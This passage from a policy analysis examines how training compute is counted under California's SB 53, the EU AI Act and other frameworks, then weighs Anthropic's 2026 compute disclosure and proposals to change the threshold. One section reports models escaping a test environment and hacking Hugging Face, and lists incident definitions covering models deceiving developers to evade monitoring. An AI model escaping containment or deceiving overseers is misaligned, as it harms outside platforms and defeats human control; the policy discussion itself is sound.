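Under the *Practical Principles* approach, 2.56 × 10^26 is a minimum, because a real project would also include experiments and abandoned runs. It is also unclear whether the "project" includes the teacher if the company trained it years earlier for another purpose.

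Attempts are part of reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, so 9.6 × 10^25 is the most natural total. But the statute only lists what the count "shall include", so a court could decide that the model was also "trained using" the computing power that produced the teacher's text. A developer this close to the threshold would be wise to treat its model as a frontier model. If it trained the teacher itself, it is already a frontier developer, and the count affects only whether it must publish a transparency report for the new model.

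### Counting from the design or from the chips

The calculations so far start from the model's architecture. The alternative is to start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves in practice. If the developer pretrained the larger model on 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and a utilisation of 40 per cent, the run would take 6 million seconds, or about 69 days:

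C = 20,000 × (6 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4.8 × 10^25

This method needs no information about the architecture or the training text, which companies often keep secret, but its result depends heavily on utilisation. Utilisation in language model training is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, according to Erben and colleagues. If the developer assumed 44 per cent instead of 40, the pretraining estimate would rise by 4.8 × 10^24, enough to lift a total of 9.6 × 10^25 over the American threshold. The Frontier Model Forum also allows a rough first estimate that multiplies chip-days by peak speed without adjusting for utilisation, which would give 1.2 × 10^26 for pretraining alone. This rough estimate is useful for ruling out models far below a threshold but can't settle a close case.

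One of the European Commission's own examples shows how far off a hardware estimate can be. The guidelines describe an unnamed one-billion-parameter language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Under the 6ND formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach this figure, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. The chips most likely ran far below 50 per cent utilisation or spent much of their time on other work, such as running a teacher model.

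The two methods also give different totals when a developer uses recomputation. If the developer of the larger pipeline repeated every forward pass once during training, the chips would perform another 2.8 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.24 × 10^26 even without the teacher's text. Repeating slightly more than a seventh of the passes would bring the total above 10^26. The Commission and the Forum exclude these operations, *Practical Principles* would count them, and SB 53 does not mention them.

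Whether a hardware estimate includes recomputation depends on how engineers measure utilisation. They can calculate useful work from the number of tokens processed per second and divide it by the chips' peak speed, which excludes repeated passes, or they can use the chips' activity logs, which include them. For a run with full recomputation, the estimate for the same chips over the same 69 days could be 4.8 × 10^25 operations by the first method or 6.4 × 10^25 by the second. The Commission's formula does not specify which method to use, although its exclusion of recomputation implies the first. The first method requires the number of operations per token, which engineers get from the architecture. The hardware estimate then shares an input with the architecture estimate, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

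The architecture method also has errors. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues find that a detailed calculation that includes attention gives about 6 per cent more operations than the simple formula. They consider this gap small, and for most models it is. For the invented pipeline, though, correcting an omission of the same proportion would raise the count from 9.6 × 10^25 to about 1.02 × 10^26.

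The Commission allows providers to use either method. Epoch AI, which runs a public database of models, prefers to count operations from the architecture when it has enough information, because hardware estimates typically require more assumptions. Erben and colleagues would require both, but they prefer hardware estimates for regulation because these are simple, work for any training technique and reveal fewer secrets. In a comparison of 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

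Their main text proposes the geometric mean of the two estimates as the official figure, but their annex specifies the harmonic mean. If the hardware estimate for the invented model were 1.4 times the architecture estimate of 9.6 × 10^25, the official total would be 1.14 × 10^26 by the geometric mean and 1.12 × 10^26 by the harmonic mean. Either total would make it a frontier model, although the more detailed calculation puts it below the threshold.

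### How much error the rules tolerate

The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The 30 per cent margin is larger than the difference between counting and excluding both the attempts and the teacher's text. An estimate of 8.4 × 10^24 operations for the smaller pipeline would be within the margin even if the true total were 1.06 × 10^25, because 30 per cent above the estimate is 1.09 × 10^25.

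A provider may not use the margin to omit a step it knows it should count. But it could include every step and still report a figure below the threshold by making several defensible assumptions that each slightly favour it. A regulator would find it hard to show that such an estimate was not the provider's best judgement.

The Forum's 5 per cent allowance covers only simplifications, such as ignoring the router in a mixture-of-experts model. Even so, a developer could report a true total of 1.01 × 10^26 as 9.6 × 10^25. *Practical Principles* calls for "reasonable estimations". SB 53 states no tolerance, so in principle a single operation can decide a model's status, although nobody can measure training compute anywhere near that precisely.

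### When a developer must give notice

In Europe, the duty to notify can begin before training. The Commission expects a provider to estimate the model's cumulative compute before starting the large pretraining run. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider must give the estimate to two significant figures (1.1 × 10^25 for the smaller pipeline) and explain how it arrived at the number. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should track actual and planned compute for as long as it develops and sells the model.

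Suppose the developer of the smaller model first plans only 10 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the teacher's text then add up to 7.4 × 10^24 operations, so no notification is due. Halfway through pretraining, the developer decides to extend reinforcement learning to 30 trillion tokens. The two-week notification period starts when the developer can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold, which in practice is when it makes that decision. The count would not pass 10^25 until the model had generated and been trained on about 26 trillion tokens of attempts, possibly months later.

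Erben and colleagues compare several possible moments for notification. Companies plan their data centres 3 to 12 months before a training run, when the estimate of its compute is still very uncertain. Two to six weeks before the run, they use small experiments to predict the large model's behaviour, and between a few days and two weeks before, they commit the chips and the final configuration. Erben and colleagues recommend notification at this last stage, because the estimate is then reliable and the company has not yet spent most of the compute. They also suggest further reports when training ends and when the model is final. A company that updates one model continuously may never have a clear moment of commitment, so they propose that it give notice when it adopts a training plan that it expects to cross the threshold.

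A provider that gives notice early has little evidence for arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission will consider forecast benchmark scores, but a forecast for an untrained model is easier to dispute than a test result. Fines for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

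SB 53 does not require a developer to notify California before a model crosses 10^26. The developer still needs to estimate the compute in advance, because its legal status depends partly on how much it intends to use. The public may learn of the model only from the transparency report, which, according to Mayer Brown (2025), is due before the developer makes the model available to third parties. A company could therefore train the invented model over many months, decide that the teacher's text doesn't count, and release the model without explaining the calculation to anyone.

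### What an outsider can check

Even an open-weight model's weights do not show how many tokens the developer used, how many attempts the model wrote or how much of the text came from a teacher model. In the hypothetical pipeline, these quantities determine whether the model exceeds the threshold.

The Commission can see the Act's technical documentation, which covers the number of operations, the training time and the energy used, and it can request further information. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a provider's architecture estimate with its hardware estimate, and both with an estimate from energy use. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they would treat a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This check could expose a company that had hidden most of a training run, but not one that omitted the teacher's text or falsified all its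 documents consistently.

Cloud companies' billing records are independent evidence of a customer's training compute. They list how many chips the customer rented, of what type and for how long, which sets an upper limit on that compute. But some developers own their chips, and others could split a run between several cloud companies. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need a foreign government's help or the developer's consent to get the records.

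The study also suggests estimating from a model's test scores how much compute it probably needed. This is the least reliable of the checks, because an outsider can't tell efficient methods from hidden compute. The sparse model that Tian and colleagues trained would have looked under-reported, since it matched a dense model that used about seven times as much compute, and a distilled model would raise the same suspicion. A surprising score is a reason to question the developer, but it can't establish the total compute used in training.

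Employees may be the best source of information about steps that leave no trace in the weights. An engineer would know, for example, whether the company had run a teacher model for three months, and EU whistleblower protection covers breaches of the AI Act. Researchers have also proposed chips that log their computations for inspectors. According to the study, this could be very effective, but the technology is not ready and would require cooperation between governments, chipmakers and cloud companies.

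### Choosing between the rules

A developer can most easily predict the total under a rule that counts only parameter updates, because it knows its model's active parameters and the planned number of tokens before training. It may still extend reinforcement learning later. The Commission's guidelines are less simple but cover more questions than any other official text. However, their list of exclusions "may change as technology evolves". The total is hardest to predict under SB 53, where the larger pipeline could count as anything from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.34 × 10^26 operations, depending on how a court treats the attempts, the teacher's text and recomputation. This uncertainty fits poorly with the instruction to the California Department of Technology to favour definitions that a developer can apply early and simply.

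Record-keeping gets harder as the count covers more. Under the Commission's rule, a developer has to log every token that its models generate for training, including text it throws away. This is easy to automate inside one company but much harder when the developer buys private text from a supplier that doesn't disclose the size of its teacher model. For 10 trillion tokens, a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would add 2 × 10^24 operations, and one with 1 trillion would add 2 × 10^25. The developer of the larger pipeline could then put its total anywhere between 9.8 × 10^25 and 1.16 × 10^26. *Practical Principles* would also require counting the teacher's training compute, which outsiders know even less about.

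The narrow rules are easier to manipulate. Under Erben and colleagues' test, a developer could lower its total by having a saved copy of its model write all the attempts in advance. In their example, answers that a model writes before a preference-training stage count as reusable data and stay out of the total. Old attempts usually teach a model less than fresh ones, which makes the loophole less useful but doesn't close it. *Practical Principles* leaves much less room to lower the total by moving work between stages, but developers could exploit its exemption for safety work. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because techniques that make a model safer often make it more capable too, and a company would decide for itself what to label as safety work.

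A broad count is the easiest for an outsider to check against chip records, because it does not require separating useful work from recomputation or training from experiments. Each exclusion makes the total a better measure of one model's training but gives an auditor another internal figure to verify. The Commission's rule is a reasonable compromise for a company that runs its own teacher model, since the company has all the figures and cannot lower its count just by generating the data beforehand. But the 30 per cent margin removes much of the rule's precision for models near the threshold.

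The most useful part of *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* may be its demand for itemised reports, which would work with any of these counting rules. If the developer reported the compute for pretraining, updates, attempts, the teacher's text and the teacher's training separately, a regulator could calculate the total under each rule and see that the model's status depended on the teacher's text. An auditor could then focus on that item by checking the logs of the chips that ran the teacher and the size of the stored dataset.

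## Whether a frontier developer can stay below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The statement accompanied the article in which Kaplan published the company's pretraining losses. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, made the same point on X. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he added that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train its models, and that many of them took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

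If Anthropic counts operations as the American state laws do, some of the most capable models of 2026 were not frontier models in the legal sense.

### What Anthropic left open

Anthropic gave no total for any individual model and did not say which models were above the line. It clarified on X that the figure includes post-training, as backslashN reports, so the low totals do not come from counting pretraining alone. Anthropic has not explained the rest of its counting method, including whether it counts the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning or the text that a larger Claude model wrote for a smaller one. Either could determine whether a model with a reported total of, say, 9 × 10^25 is above the line.

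The figure may also leave out compute used to train earlier versions of the model. 机器之心 describes the figure as the compute of a single training run, though this may only be the reporter's paraphrase. If the description is accurate and Anthropic built the model by continuing to train an older one, the legal total could be larger, because the state laws add the two runs together.

The word "most" also means that the largest models could exceed the threshold. Anthropic's strongest models are Mythos and Fable, and its Opus models are a level below. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too. On this reading, the models below the threshold are earlier Opus versions and the smaller models.

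Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. That guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

The second estimate is a quarter of the first. Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so the estimate doesn't independently confirm it. But the difference between the two estimates shows how far a careful outsider can be from the true figure when a company publishes neither its parameter counts nor its token counts.

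The disclosure covers only released models. Kaplan's charts also include three internal ones, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to 机器之心. Anthropic has not published the training compute of any of the three. It has postponed a pretraining run to January 2027. Nesov guesses that this run will use a total of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times the American threshold.

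A single model above 10^26, even an unreleased one, brings its developer under the state laws. Anthropic evidently regards itself as covered, since it published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The disclosure therefore affects the rules that apply model by model, such as the transparency report on release and the duty to report incidents, but not whether the company is covered.

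### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a closed-off test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts a few days later. None of this triggered California's law, and the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

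SB 53 did not apply, possibly because the models were below 10^26 operations or because the hack was not the kind of incident that the law requires developers to report. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". That phrase more naturally refers to the seriousness of an incident than to training compute, but it does not rule out the compute explanation.

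The text of the statute is more helpful. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

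Nobody has reported that the hack injured anyone or came near the statute's measure of catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). That rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth is arguable, because a model that escapes a sandbox has certainly got around its developer's controls. But the state would still have had to find that the models used deception and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition of an incident alone was therefore enough to leave the hack outside the law, even if both models had used ten times the threshold amount of compute.

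In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of such incidents includes behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose confidential information, even if no one is injured. But OpenAI kept the term "frontier model", so the amendment would not have covered its two models if they were below 10^26 operations. This also suggests that the compute threshold was not the reason the law excluded them.

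State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the governor's veto of the earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. That bill used the same figure of 10^26 operations but defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting autonomously without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published in November, sets out the state's own recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and independent testing during and after training. It cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

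The definition of an incident is therefore the better-supported reason, but compute could be a second one, since OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models. The stage of training could also matter. Suppose a developer tests a model after 8 × 10^25 operations and plans to stop training at 1.2 × 10^26. The developer already counts as a frontier developer because it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but the model has not yet passed that threshold. On a strict reading, an escape during that test would not involve a frontier model.

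The Claude models below the compute threshold would fall outside SB 53's incident-reporting rules, because all four kinds of incident are defined in terms of a frontier model, directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither deadline would apply if a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations escaped and people were hurt.

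### Falling below through efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Their later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), puts scores from many tests on a single scale, so that even models with no tests in common can be compared. It estimates a gain of about sixfold a year.

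The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a think-tank commentary, identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to exceed 10^26 operations. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations then with about 3.7 × 10^24 in December 2026. If it improves threefold, the developer would need 1.3 × 10^25. Both figures are far below the American threshold, and the first is also below the European one.

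These average rates combine different kinds of improvements, including better data, architecture and post-training, so a company cannot count on a sixfold reduction in compute for each model it trains. Nesov guesses that the pretraining methods that became available in 2026 reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, Anthropic would still need about 10^26 to produce an equally good model with these methods, and more to match Fable 5.2.

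As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so that level can fall below a fixed compute threshold. New frontier models may not fall below it, because a developer can use the efficiency gain to train a better model with the same compute. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described an "access effect", in which more developers can reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", in which the leaders reach a higher one. The three researchers expected the companies with the most compute to discover dangerous capabilities first.

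Anthropic's disclosure suggests that at least one leading developer has not put all of its growing resources into larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 and that frontier training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Three more years at 4.5-fold growth would have brought the largest runs to about 1.8 × 10^27 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than an eighteenth of that. The gap is wide, although the comparison is not like for like because the trend concerns the largest models.

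Anthropic could probably have trained these models for longer. A cluster of 100,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in about a month, and the leading companies have more chips than that, though they also need them for experiments and for answering customers' requests. A smaller model costs less to run per request, so a company with many customers has a commercial reason to keep its models small, regardless of the law.

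Estimates of training compute vary widely among other companies' models. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the American threshold. It also argued in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave a better return. The lower estimates are just under 10^25 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining and perhaps 2 × 10^25 for Kimi K3. Training compute for leading models of 2025 and 2026 thus varies by a factor of at least 50, much more than the difference in their abilities would suggest.

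### Forecasts of how many models the law would cover

Until recently, most commentators worried that the thresholds would cover too many models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that SB 53 could come to cover more developers as computing became cheaper and investment grew. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected the compute available for training and how developers would divide it among models of different sizes. Their 90 per cent ranges for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

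The Center for Data Innovation cites a separate Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Steady growth from 30 to 200 would be about 1.9-fold a year. That gives 56 models at the end of 2028 if both dates mean the end of the year, or 106 if they mean the beginning. Both numbers are within Kumar and Manning's range.

Checking the forecasts against actual models is harder, because companies disclose too few compute totals for an exact count. In June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25 operations, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first. Developers had therefore added about 13 a year. They would have to add about 21 a year to reach 103 by the end of 2028, and almost 80 a year to reach 306. The lower end of the forecast requires only moderate growth, and Anthropic's disclosure is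 consistent with it, since a model with fewer than 10^26 operations can easily exceed 10^25.

The forecast for 10^26 looks less secure. Anthropic releases several models a year, and outsiders had estimated that some of them exceeded that threshold. If estimates for OpenAI and Google are too high by a similar factor, the number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 could be well short of 30. But two years remain, and a few companies could make up the difference if they start runs on the scale that Nesov expects for January 2027, particularly if they then build several products from each base model. A lasting shift of compute towards reinforcement learning on small models or towards inference would keep the count low even if total spending grew as expected.

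### Staying below on purpose

A developer could also keep a model under the threshold to avoid legal duties. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of compliance and how much capability the developer would give up.

Compliance is cheap for a leading company. If the reports, risk assessments and records required 50 employees at a full cost of $400,000 each per year, the company would spend $20 million a year. OpenAI spent 250 times as much, $5 billion, on research compute in 2024. California's civil penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so even breaking the law would cost little by comparison. Publicity and the risk of making a false statement may matter more to a company than the money, but their cost is hard to estimate.

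Yearly rates of algorithmic progress give a rough measure of the capability a developer loses by training with less compute. A developer that halves a model's training compute has to wait until training methods become twice as efficient to reach the same capability. The table shows how long a developer would wait if it cut a planned run to 10^26 operations.

| Planned training compute | Wait at sixfold progress a year | Wait at threefold progress a year |
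|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10^26 | 10 days | 16 days |
| 2 × 10^26 | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 11 months | 18 months |
| 10^27 | 15 months | 25 months |

For a company competing for the lead, being 11 months behind would cost far more than $20 million, and its rivals would keep improving in the meantime. But a developer that plans to exceed the threshold only slightly would lose almost nothing by giving up ten days of progress or moving a little computation into a step that the law does not clearly count. Deliberate avoidance, if it occurs, is therefore most likely among models that would otherwise end up just above a threshold.

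Even then, the benefit is small if the company has another model above the threshold, because it avoids only the transparency report and the incident rules for the smaller model. To avoid the law entirely, the company would have to keep every model below the threshold, including internal models and any large teacher it uses for distillation, and not intend to exceed it. A start-up has even less reason to try, because its revenue is too low for the heaviest duties to apply.

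The incentive to stay below the threshold is stronger in Europe, because the fines are heavier and the threshold is low enough for smaller developers to exceed. But the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so a developer that stays under it can't be sure of avoiding the duties.

There is no publicly documented case of a developer keeping a model below a legal compute threshold to avoid the law. The fine-tuning route that Lawfare describes for companies such as Cursor is hypothetical. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's position just below the European threshold is not strong evidence of avoidance, because DeepSeek published the numbers that let anyone calculate the model's training compute, and its limited access to chips is enough to explain a modest run. A developer trying to avoid the threshold would also have left more room for post-training.

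Anthropic does not seem to be avoiding the threshold deliberately either. The company volunteered the information, accepts that SB 53 applies to it and has proposed lowering the American threshold to 10^25. Postponing its training run does deliberately limit its compute, but Anthropic presents this as a voluntary step to slow progress at the frontier. If the run is as large as Nesov expects, it will exceed every existing threshold.

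The lack of cases is weak evidence that avoidance doesn't happen. California's law has been in force for less than a year, those in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect, and a developer just below the threshold does not have to disclose its training compute. Economists detect avoidance of tax thresholds by looking for an unusual number of incomes just under them. The same test would work for training compute only if most developers published their totals.

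Companies will design products around a technical limit when enough money depends on it, as chip export controls have shown. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400, and later the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3. Without these changes, Nvidia would have lost access to a market worth billions of dollars. The American AI laws forbid nothing of comparable value, so developers have much less reason to keep training just below the threshold. They would have more reason if legislators attached heavier duties or a licence requirement to the same threshold.

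### Compute as a measure of risk or a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor guide to risk. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, training methods and tool use all improve a model without adding much to the compute counted. Scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than they predict its abilities. Legislators had also set the thresholds above nearly every model that existed at the time, without evidence that danger begins there.

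Hooker gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 that outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger one from 2023. The published parameter and token counts imply that pretraining took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations for the smaller model and 3.8 × 10^24 for the larger one, more than five times as many. A compute threshold between those two figures would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

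The main defence of thresholds comes from Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). The first version appeared two months before Hooker's essay, so it answers this kind of objection but not the essay itself. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that a regulator can measure it early and cheaply, and that it rises with capability closely enough to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. They would then use evaluations of the model to decide what precautions are necessary.

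False alarms are tolerable in a first filter because the closer look will clear harmless models. Missed models are a more serious problem because nobody examines them afterwards. Heim and Koessler's defence is therefore a good answer to the Center for Data Innovation's complaint that harmless models may fall under the rules, provided that the closer look is quick and can exempt them. The defence is weaker against Anthropic's disclosure, which shows that a filter set at 10^26 now misses models that have advanced the frontier.

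Much of this is due to the passage of time. The disclosure came just over three years after President Biden's executive order. If methods become three times as efficient each year, 10^26 operations in December 2026 achieve what would have taken about 3 × 10^27 with the methods of October 2023. If they become six times as efficient each year, the equivalent is about 2.6 × 10^28. By leaving the number unchanged, the states have in effect raised the threshold at least thirtyfold in terms of capability, which supports Hooker's criticism of a fixed number.

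The stronger claim, that compute is a poor indicator of risk, has less support. Among models that one company trains in the same period with similar methods, those trained with more compute still tend to be more capable. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, but he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If Nesov is right that Mythos and Fable are above 10^26, the American threshold still covers the strongest models of the company whose disclosure raised the doubts. The European threshold, 10^25, probably covers many of the company's other models too.

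The same disagreement has begun over international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN considers Anthropic's figures bad news for such plans, because they suggest that a group with a modest, unmonitored cluster could train a dangerous model sooner than the plans' designers assume. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, and that even with the latest methods a model like Fable 5.0 may still need about 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders can't confirm either claim while Anthropic keeps the compute totals for individual models private.

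Heim and Koessler's defence also relies on a second stage that the American laws mostly lack. The European Commission can correct the filter's mistakes in individual cases, but no official in the three states can. A separate weakness, which the Hugging Face hack exposed, is that a model can pass through the filter and still do something serious that its developer has no duty to report.

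## Changing the definition

Six months before Anthropic disclosed its training figures, it proposed a lower compute threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June and written mainly for the US federal government, would cover large developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and the same as the EU's. Other proposals would let the threshold change over time, regulate developers based on their size, or test what a model can do.

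### A fixed threshold of 10^25

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats these figures.

The size tests matter more under Anthropic's framework than in California. SB 53 imposes some duties on anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations and uses revenue only to decide who has heavier ones. Under the framework, a company below both size thresholds has no duties. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report in California but would have no duties under the framework. A laboratory with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on research would have only the lighter duties in California but the full set under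 the framework. If California changed only its compute threshold, from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the lighter duties would reach small companies that the framework exempts.

The lower threshold would bring in many of the models that the state laws now miss. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, exceeds it, as does any Claude model between 10^25 and 10^26. It would also settle some disputes over counting. The larger training pipeline in the earlier example came to between 8.4 × 10^25 and 1.34 × 10^26 operations under SB 53, depending on what a court included, and all of those totals are above 10^25. But the same dispute would arise for smaller models. A pipeline a tenth the size could total 8.4 × 10^24 or 1.06 × 10^25, and the framework's scope provisions contain no counting rule to decide between them.

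Sparse models can still fall below a threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 and V4.1-Flash each needed less than half that amount for pretraining, and V4-Pro needed just under the full amount.

The framework would still cover some distilled models, because several of its duties apply to the company. A covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. A student model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations would therefore appear in its developer's report if that developer had also trained a model large enough to make it a covered developer. A small company that distilled someone else's model would not be covered.

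Even if both of OpenAI's models had been above 10^25 operations, the lower threshold might not have made the Hugging Face hack reportable. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident largely follows California's. It drops the condition that stolen weights must lead to death or injury, but it still counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

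### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10^25 operations is too low. In October 2026, he wrote on X that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, he added that leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

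The figure of 10^27 looks too high for most current models. Four days after Sacks's remarks, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26, and backslashN quotes it as adding that many "used considerably less". Those models therefore used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, which is fifty times the threshold. A figure of a hundred times the threshold fits the training runs that outsiders expect in 2027 better than the models on sale in 2026.

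Sacks's claim about what will "eventually" happen is stronger. At the older estimate of $100 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^25 costs about $10 million. Many start-ups can already raise that much, and the price falls as chips improve. Compute alone would soon stop separating large companies from small ones, so only the size tests would do so. A company with $50 million in AI revenue that tripled every year would pass $500 million in just over two years.

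Who the draft bill covers depends partly on whether it keeps those size tests. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the draft keeps the tests, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for the next few years, and Anthropic would be among the few companies with the full set of duties.

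Fine-tuning could still widen the scope. Suppose a software company with $600 million in AI revenue adapts an open-weight model that somebody else trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. The framework covers those who "develop AI models requiring more than" the threshold, but it is unclear whether the original training counts towards the software company's total. If it does, Sacks's warning applies to every successful company that builds on open weights. The bill could avoid this by setting a minimum size for modifications, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did.

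### The federal bills

Anthropic's draft competes with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Critics and supporters of the two proposals have argued mostly about the powers they would grant, rather than which models they should cover. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft lets the evaluators who check AI companies certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards and license them. The draft also requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it can block a dangerous model.

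The federal definition would matter more because both bills would override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's draft would displace state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). These are the main duties that California, New York and Illinois attach to the 10^26 threshold, so the state definition would have little remaining effect. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording.

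Hashim also complains that the draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so that only Congress could tighten the rules. The June framework was more flexible because it had a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. That review would be worth keeping, because if training methods become three to six times as efficient each year, they cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold within 15 to 25 months.

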